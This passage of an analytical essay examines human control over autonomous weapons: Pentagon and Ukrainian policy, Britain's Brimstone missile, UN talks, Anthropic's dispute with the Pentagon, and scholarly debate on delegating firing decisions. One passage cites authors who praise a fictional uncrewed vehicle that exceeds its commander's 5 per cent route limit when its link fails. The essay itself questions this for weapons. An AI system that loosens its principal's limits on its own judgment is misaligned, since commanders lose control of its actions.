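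Funding is also growing quickly. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the Pentagon then requested about $54 billion for the 2027 fiscal year, 240 times as much. The defence secretary proposed a command for autonomous warfare in October 2026, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Reviewers will probably find it harder to delay a weapon when a command is waiting for it.

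If Congress put limits into law, the Pentagon could not remove them by itself. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in mid-2026, but its approval does not make them law (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

### Does Ukraine have a rule?

In August 2026 UNITED24 Media reported that Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets "in the final stages of interception". The same article said that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for using autonomous weapons.

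Both statements can be true if the ministry has internal rules but the government has not adopted a national policy. The ministry could then change or suspend its rules without a vote in parliament. The wording could also mean that the verification requirement covers only interceptor drones. The article does not quote the rules or say when they took effect, so it is unclear whether they applied in 2024, when, according to a developer, ten drones attacked Russian positions on their own.

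The one-click interceptor system that the ministry announced in June 2026 seems to conflict with even the narrow version. If a person must verify the target in the final stages, the operator would need to look again after the first click, when a jammer on the target may have cut the video. The ministry may count the first click as verification, or the system may require a second click that the ministry didn't mention in its announcement.

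The ministry is under pressure both to automate faster and to keep humans in control. Danylo Tsvok, who heads its AI centre, told the Associated Press that Ukraine must make decisions faster than its enemy and that AI is "about our survival". In the same interview, which NDTV carried as *Ukraine Bets On Battlefield AI As The Race For Weapons Autonomy Intensifies*, he said he expected autonomous interceptors to spread soon but insisted that the goal was not "100% autonomy". His centre receives money from the British Ministry of Defence, and Ukraine wants closer ties with Western armies, so it could lose support if it openly abandoned human control.

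So far the prohibition has not prevented tests, such as those in Crimea that Fedorov disclosed. The tests may have had special permission, or the ministry may not apply its rule to experiments. Either way, the rule seems to restrain routine use more than development. McAuliffe worries that battlefield incentives will eventually lead both armies to take targeting decisions away from humans.

Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine. Experiments on automation bias partly support him, but they also show that many people overrule wrong advice when they have reliable evidence against it. A verification rule therefore does more good if it also guarantees the operator a usable picture of the target.

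### Brimstone

War can also tighten control, as it did with Britain's Brimstone missile. The Royal Air Force (RAF) bought it to destroy columns of Soviet-style tanks. A pilot fired the missile towards an area, where it used radar to search for vehicles that matched a stored description of armour and selected which one to hit. The crew could set where the search began and ended, so that the missile ignored anything outside the area and destroyed itself if it found no target.

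This was of little use in Afghanistan. The Taliban had no tank columns, and its fighters used the same pickup trucks and motorcycles as civilians. British rules of engagement required a person to identify the target, and a radar could not distinguish a fighter's truck from a farmer's. In 2008 the RAF introduced a version with a second seeker that follows a laser spot. An aircrew or a soldier on the ground points the laser at a vehicle and can keep it there until impact, or move it away if a civilian appears.

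The RAF acquired this version through a fast-track process for urgent wartime needs. The United States treats urgency as grounds for skipping a review, but in this case it led to more human control. The same change made the missile useful again, so commanders could obey the rule without giving anything up.

The older mode remained available, however. When RAF jets attacked an armoured column in Libya in September 2011, they appear to have fired a salvo of about two dozen Brimstones that found their own targets by radar. The targets were tanks in open country, which the mode was designed to attack. Commanders could still loosen the control that the RAF had tightened for an earlier war.

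### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The group's mandate left open whether the agreement would be legally binding.

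International talks on autonomous weapons run by consensus, so one government can block a result that nearly all others want. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on the weapons and three, including Russia, voted against it, but such resolutions are not binding. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March that states still had no agreed definition of the weapons. In August, UNITED24 Media reported that states were still negotiating possible rules.

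No decision by the review conference could have changed the law for armies already fighting in late 2026, because a new protocol takes effect six months after 20 states have accepted it and binds only the states that join. The treaty improves on the 1907 convention by keeping states that have joined a protocol bound towards each other even if another country in the war has not joined. But in a war between two countries, the protocol does not apply between them if either refuses to join. Russia has consistently opposed a binding treaty.

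### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American AI company Anthropic asked the Pentagon for contractual assurances that its Claude models would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

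Courts have disagreed about the government's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold another, made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

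The government has a serious argument that a company able to switch off a model during a battle might endanger the soldiers relying on it, and that the company's executives are unelected. CSIS similarly argues that the military should own its targeting software so that "CEO-level decisions" cannot interrupt it. But a supplier is one of the few outsiders that can refuse to take part before a weapon exists, and it does not answer to the commander who wants the weapon.

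The June memorandum further weakened suppliers by barring them from disabling models the military has already deployed (Constantin, 2026, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*). A supplier can still refuse to sell, but once it has delivered a model, it loses its quickest way to enforce any limit and would have to rely on a court or the customer's promise. The Pentagon can also turn to a competitor that asks for fewer limits.

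### What made a rule hold

| Rule | Could others tell if someone broke it? | Who could loosen it? | Did it help the people it bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour mine | Only by recovering a mine | Any state that stayed out | Partly, since an hour was enough to escape |
| Positive human control | No, it had no test | Nobody needed to | It cost them nothing |
| Directive 3000.09 | Mostly only inside the Pentagon | The deputy secretary, or a new directive | Partly, through testing |
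| Ukraine's verification rule | Rarely, since jammed drones may leave no record | Apparently the ministry | Partly, through allied support |
| Laser-guided Brimstone | Yes, someone had to aim the laser | Commanders, by choosing another mode | Yes, it made the missile usable |
| Anthropic's limits | Only if the company could see how the military used its models | The company | Not in the Pentagon's view |

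Brimstone's laser is the clearest success in Afghanistan, mainly because obeying the rule gave pilots a better weapon for that war. The British mine notices lasted for a similar reason, since Britain would have hurt its blockade by breaking its word to neutral countries. A rule is much harder to enforce when it weakens a force whose enemy ignores it. Ukraine would be in that position if Russia used self-targeting drones on a large scale.

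Precise wording helped only when something enforced it. The one-hour limit was exact, but nobody could inspect a mine before it went into the sea. Patriot crews, by contrast, had to ask an Air Force controller before each launch, so the controller knew at once whether they had asked. That rule was still in force in 2017.

A limit built into a weapon is harder to remove in a hurry than one that exists only in writing. If a drone cannot search for new targets without its operator, a commander cannot change that simply by giving an order. Removing the limit takes new software, which gives people some time to object. But on many drones that may take only a few days, and Ukrainian developers have been updating their software throughout the war.

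## Whether delegating the firing decision means losing control

Writers on automated weapons disagree about whether decisions made before launch, such as limits in a drone's software, keep people in control once the weapon fires by itself. Bode and Watts put most weight on what a person can do at the moment of attack, and argue that armed forces have let this shrink for decades. Others hold that people can control a weapon by deciding in advance what it may do, and that having a person make the final decision to fire sometimes makes things worse.

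### How a habit becomes a standard

The argument that Bode and Watts make has four steps:

1. Armed forces automated air defence for practical reasons, because aircraft and missiles got faster and crews had less time to react.
2. With each upgrade the machine took over more tasks, and operators went from working the weapon to watching it.
3. Governments treated these changes as technical matters, so there was little public debate about how small the operator's role should be.
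4. That reduced role came to seem normal, and it now influences what states will accept as human control over newer weapons.

The history of Phalanx and Patriot supports the first two steps. Officials also still cite speed as the practical reason. In 2019 Vice Admiral Jon Hill, who ran the US Missile Defense Agency, said that at today's speeds there was "no other answer" than to use artificial intelligence.

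There has been some debate about automation in air defence. Human Rights Watch criticised it in 2012, and Hawley had done so much earlier. After *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, a seven-year research project led to changes in the Aegis displays. These changes were meant to help operators do the job that automation had left them, but Bode and Watts found no sign that governments had reconsidered whether people could do that job.

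*Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (Bode and Huelss, 2018) argued that scholars pay too much attention to norms that states debate and too little to those that grow out of practice. A norm here means a group's shared idea of appropriate behaviour, which need not be written down. *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity* (Bode, 2023) applied this to human control and argued that the autonomous technology already in weapons has shaped how states think about that control.

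A British parliamentary answer shows what such a norm might look like. Lord Astor, replying for the Ministry of Defence in November 2014, wrote that even with systems like Phalanx "a human is required to authorise weapons release". In automatic mode, Phalanx fires without anyone approving the shot. He may have counted switching the gun on as authorisation, in which case the word's official meaning had become the smallest possible human role. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants strict rules, also judged that Phalanx seemed to stay within meaningful human control.

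Neither example proves that habit produced the standard. The campaign gave reasons for its view, and it may also have doubted that navies would support a treaty that threatened their ships' defences. Practice can also shift toward more human control, as it did when the US Air Force took firing authority away from Patriot batteries in 2003 and when the RAF bought a Brimstone missile that a person had to aim.

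### What 28 systems can show

Bode and Watts back their argument with a catalogue of 28 air defence systems, which at least 60 states have operated. Eleven are short-range systems like Phalanx, eleven are wider-area systems like Patriot, and six are mainly for stopping ballistic missiles. The catalogue covers the main producing countries and runs from the 1970s to the present. Bode and Watts deliberately included weapons that others had called unproblematic, as well as the types that had shot down airliners.

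Bode and Watts drew their information from manufacturers' marketing, defence ministries, think tanks, the press and existing databases. None of these sources measures human control directly, so they estimated it from how quickly a system can go from detecting a target to attacking it in automatic mode, and how many targets it can handle at once. Five of the short-range systems reportedly need about six seconds from detection to attack. Russia's longer-range S-400 needs nine or ten and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once.

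Bode and Watts's entries are good evidence that automatic firing is old and widespread, and that many crews supervise weapons that can act faster than a person can deliberate. They are weaker evidence of what those crews do. Rules of engagement are mostly secret, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a gun that can fire by itself spends nearly all its service in manual mode. Manufacturers also have reasons to exaggerate automation to buyers and play it down before the United Nations, and they rarely publicise failed tests. The word "autonomous" may only mean that a battery can operate apart from its network. Bode and Watts acknowledge most of these problems and call their entries indicative rather than definite.

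The six-second figure also measures only the machine's speed. A crew may have longer to decide, because an operator may have been following an aircraft for several minutes before it meets the criteria for an attack. Some upgrades give operators more information to judge with. Thales, which makes the Crotale system, says that a new infrared camera lets the crew see whether a radar contact is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone.

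Bode and Watts base their account of the operator's role in combat on five failures: the shootdowns of Iran Air 655, MH17 and PS752, and the two Patriot fratricides of 2003. They chose these partly because prominent cases are the best documented. The cases can show how control fails, but not how often, because nobody has counted the crews who were right to overrule a machine or right not to. Bode and Watts consider the airliner cases representative of others, including Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, but a Soviet fighter pilot shot that aircraft down.

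People also made the decision to fire on Iran Air 655 and PS752, and probably on MH17. These cases are strong evidence that a person can make the firing decision without having real control, but they provide little evidence about whether handing that decision to a machine makes matters worse. Only the Patriot cases bear directly on that question, and the public record does not establish which mode the battery was in when it shot down the Tornado.

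### Control before the weapon fires

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen objects to judging control by the seconds after activation. People decide what a weapon is for, write the description of its targets, test it, choose where to use it and switch it on. Hundreds of people may be involved over several months. Schraagen compares ignoring all this to blaming a nurse for a medication error caused by the way the hospital works.

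Phalanx fits this account well, since operators set the limits on what it will attack. Schraagen extends the point to loitering munitions, arguing that they "select" a target only in the sense of finding one of the kind people chose when programming them. On this view, a munition that searches for any enemy radar differs only in degree from a missile aimed at a particular radar.

Bode agrees that early decisions matter. In the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, she says that designers often determine whether people can understand and question a system's output, and that people can change only so much once the system is in use. The disagreement is about whether good early decisions can make up for an operator who later cannot judge the target.

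Decisions made in advance can keep an automated weapon under human control only as far as the people making them can foresee what it will meet. If designers describe an enemy missile too narrowly, the weapon will fail to recognize a real one that flies a little slower than expected. If they describe it too broadly, the weapon may fire at friendly aircraft, as Patriot did at the Tornado. Testers cannot try every combination of circumstances. Schraagen's comparison with self-driving cars illustrates the problem. Companies tested the cars mostly in sunny California and Arizona, and the cars struggled with situations that human drivers handle easily. The problem is worse for weapons, because war differs even more from the conditions on a test range.

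Testing also gives people control only if they act on the results. The US Army's tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but the Army went to war in 2003 without fully fixing the fault.

### When a person makes the weapon worse

In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, the philosopher Davidovic (2022) argues that requiring a person's approval can do harm. Some weapons have to react faster than people can. Others, such as large groups of drones that constantly exchange data, may behave in ways an operator cannot follow. If such a weapon works better without a person in the loop, it is hard to justify adding one for safety.

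Suppose a ship's gun stops eight of every ten missiles when it fires automatically, but only four when it has to wait for a person's approval. Requiring approval is then worthwhile only if it prevents mistaken shots that would have done at least as much damage as the four extra missiles that get through. There are almost no mistaken shots to prevent when no other aircraft are nearby, but there might be many near an airport.

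Davidovic also suspects that developers can make the human check ineffective through their design choices. In one imagined test, operators keep rejecting correct identifications when something that looks like a school bus is next to the target. The developers remove the distracting detail from the display, the operators agree with the machine more often, and the test scores improve. The operators still have a veto, but they see less of the information that might lead them to use it.

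Bode and Watts could accept nearly all of this, since they too think that many human checks are empty. They want to restore the operator's knowledge and time, and to make both a requirement of international law. Davidovic thinks that insisting on a human in the loop distracts from other safeguards, and that it may be better not to use AI at all in some cases, such as weapons that use facial recognition.

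Davidovic sees no significant moral difference between choosing one person to attack and describing a class of people to attack within an area, provided the information is equally good. Davidovic's example is an enemy in uniform who carries a rocket launcher towards a friendly base. A base defence system could look for exactly those features.

The proviso is weak because information that was good when somebody wrote the description may be out of date when the weapon fires. By then, the man may have dropped the launcher and raised his hands. A person watching might notice, but the software will react only if its designers built it to recognise surrender. Whether a person would do better is, as Davidovic says, an empirical question, but the article supports its answer with examples rather than measurements.

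### Command instead of control

Some writers would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) borrows the idea of an advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. Commanders would write an "advance control directive" for a weapon that will operate when nobody can intervene.

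Commanders would prepare the directive by working through the weapon's decisions in simulation with lawyers and technical experts, slowing down fast events until people could follow them. The directive would state what the weapon may and must not do. This addresses the shortage of time better than a veto that must be used within seconds, because a commander can deliberate for weeks. It would also create a record that others could examine after an attack.

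Devitt does not claim that a directive makes every weapon acceptable. The less controversial examples are a smart torpedo sent to disable a ship, automated cyber defence and robots that look for trapped miners, which operate in more predictable surroundings and are less likely to cause unintended harm. Devitt also holds commanders responsible only if they could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. A directive can make a commander answerable for an attack that no one was able to stop.

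Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) base *Meaningful Human Command* on mission command, a military doctrine in which commanders state the purpose and limits of a task and let subordinates decide how to carry it out. They argue that direct control depends on a simple machine and a reliable communications link, and that it gives up the speed armies want from autonomy.

Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a fictional uncrewed vehicle taking a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander orders it to report back with a recommendation if a change of route will add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that will add 7 per cent, but the vehicle's message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves when the message arrives. They present this as the kind of initiative a good subordinate would show.

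That behaviour may be right for an ambulance, but on a weapon it would loosen a limit whenever the link failed, and jamming makes such failures routine. A human subordinate who exceeds an order can also draw on years of shared training and a sense of what the commander would never want. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command, does not apply to machines. A commander can be confident in how a machine will behave only if it has been tested in conditions like those it will face.

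### A gun at sea and a drone over a city

A captain who expects missiles in the open ocean and has the Phalanx gun on automatic knows that very little except a missile will fly fast and low straight at the ship. If radar shows no aircraft within 50 kilometres, a jet at 250 metres per second would need about three minutes to come within the gun's range. The captain's knowledge therefore stays valid for about three minutes, and the crew can renew it by watching the radar.

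By Bode and Watts's standard, control is weak when the gun fires, since nobody can deliberate in the last few seconds. But there is hardly anything left to deliberate about, because the captain has in effect already decided to shoot down any attacking missile, and the gun carries out that decision. A strict rule that an operator must be able to assess each target would prohibit automatic fire here, which would endanger the crew and protect almost nobody.

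Suppose a commander sends a self-targeting drone over a city to search for military trucks for ten minutes, with no link to an operator. People have again designed the weapon, tested it, described its targets, limited its area and time, and launched it. This is formally the same kind of control as the captain had, but the commander can predict much less of what will happen.

The software may choose the wrong truck. In the earlier example of a town where nearly all the trucks were civilian, more than half of the software's targets were civilian too. Even an attack on the right truck can endanger people nearby. In a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre, an average of three or four people will be within 15 metres of any given point, although walls would shield some of them. Someone may have last looked at the area 25 minutes before the strike, and nobody can call the drone back. The Russian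 drone in Zaporizhzhia killed three people when it hit a wall on the way to its target, which no description of the target could have prevented.

The commander can foresee that the drone may well kill civilians, but not which ones, how many, or whether the attack will be worth it. A decision to fire is supposed to include those judgements, but in this case nobody makes them.

| Fact to establish | Gun over open sea | Drone over a city | What could change the answer |
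|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter: harmless things that match the target description | Almost none | Many | Helicopters near the ship, or a search area with only military vehicles |
| Predictability | High, since the task is narrow and easy to rehearse | Low, since streets, weather and disguises vary | Tests in the same conditions |
| Civilians near the target | Normally none | Likely | A shipping lane, or a district that everyone has left |
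| Time since a person last looked | Seconds, if the crew is watching | Up to 25 minutes | A distracted crew, or a live video link |
| Ability to recall | The crew can stop the gun, but has seconds to do it | None | A working link and somebody watching |
| Cost of waiting for a person | The missile may hit the ship | Usually a missed truck | A truck that is about to launch a missile |

These facts can change without any change to the weapon. In February 1991, the American frigate *Jarrett* had its Phalanx gun on automatic near the battleship *Missouri* when *Missouri* launched chaff against an Iraqi missile. The gun fired at the chaff and four rounds hit *Missouri*, though nobody was hurt. The gun worked as designed, but the chaff had filled the area with false targets. A self-targeting drone could be much easier to control than usual if it searched for radars along a stretch of front that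 civilians had left, and destroyed itself after a set time.

So delegating the firing decision does not always mean losing control. People keep control if they can predict fairly accurately what the weapon will attack, and who else will be there, for as long as it operates without them. If they can't, a live link helps only if the person at the other end can see the target and has time to think. Without those conditions, requiring that person's approval would add little, as the airliner cases show.

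Outsiders can seldom check most of these facts because armies rarely publish error rates, search limits or rules of engagement, and official descriptions are unreliable. Bode notes that the Turkish company STM advertised its Kargu-2 drone as having autonomous and manual modes. But when a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used it to attack without human supervision, the company replied that the operator fully performs the drone's missions.

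The argument that practice sets the standard matters most here, because a government could defend the drone over the city by pointing to the ship's gun, which nearly everyone accepts. In both cases a person set the limits and switched the weapon on, and a treaty that required only those two steps would permit both weapons.
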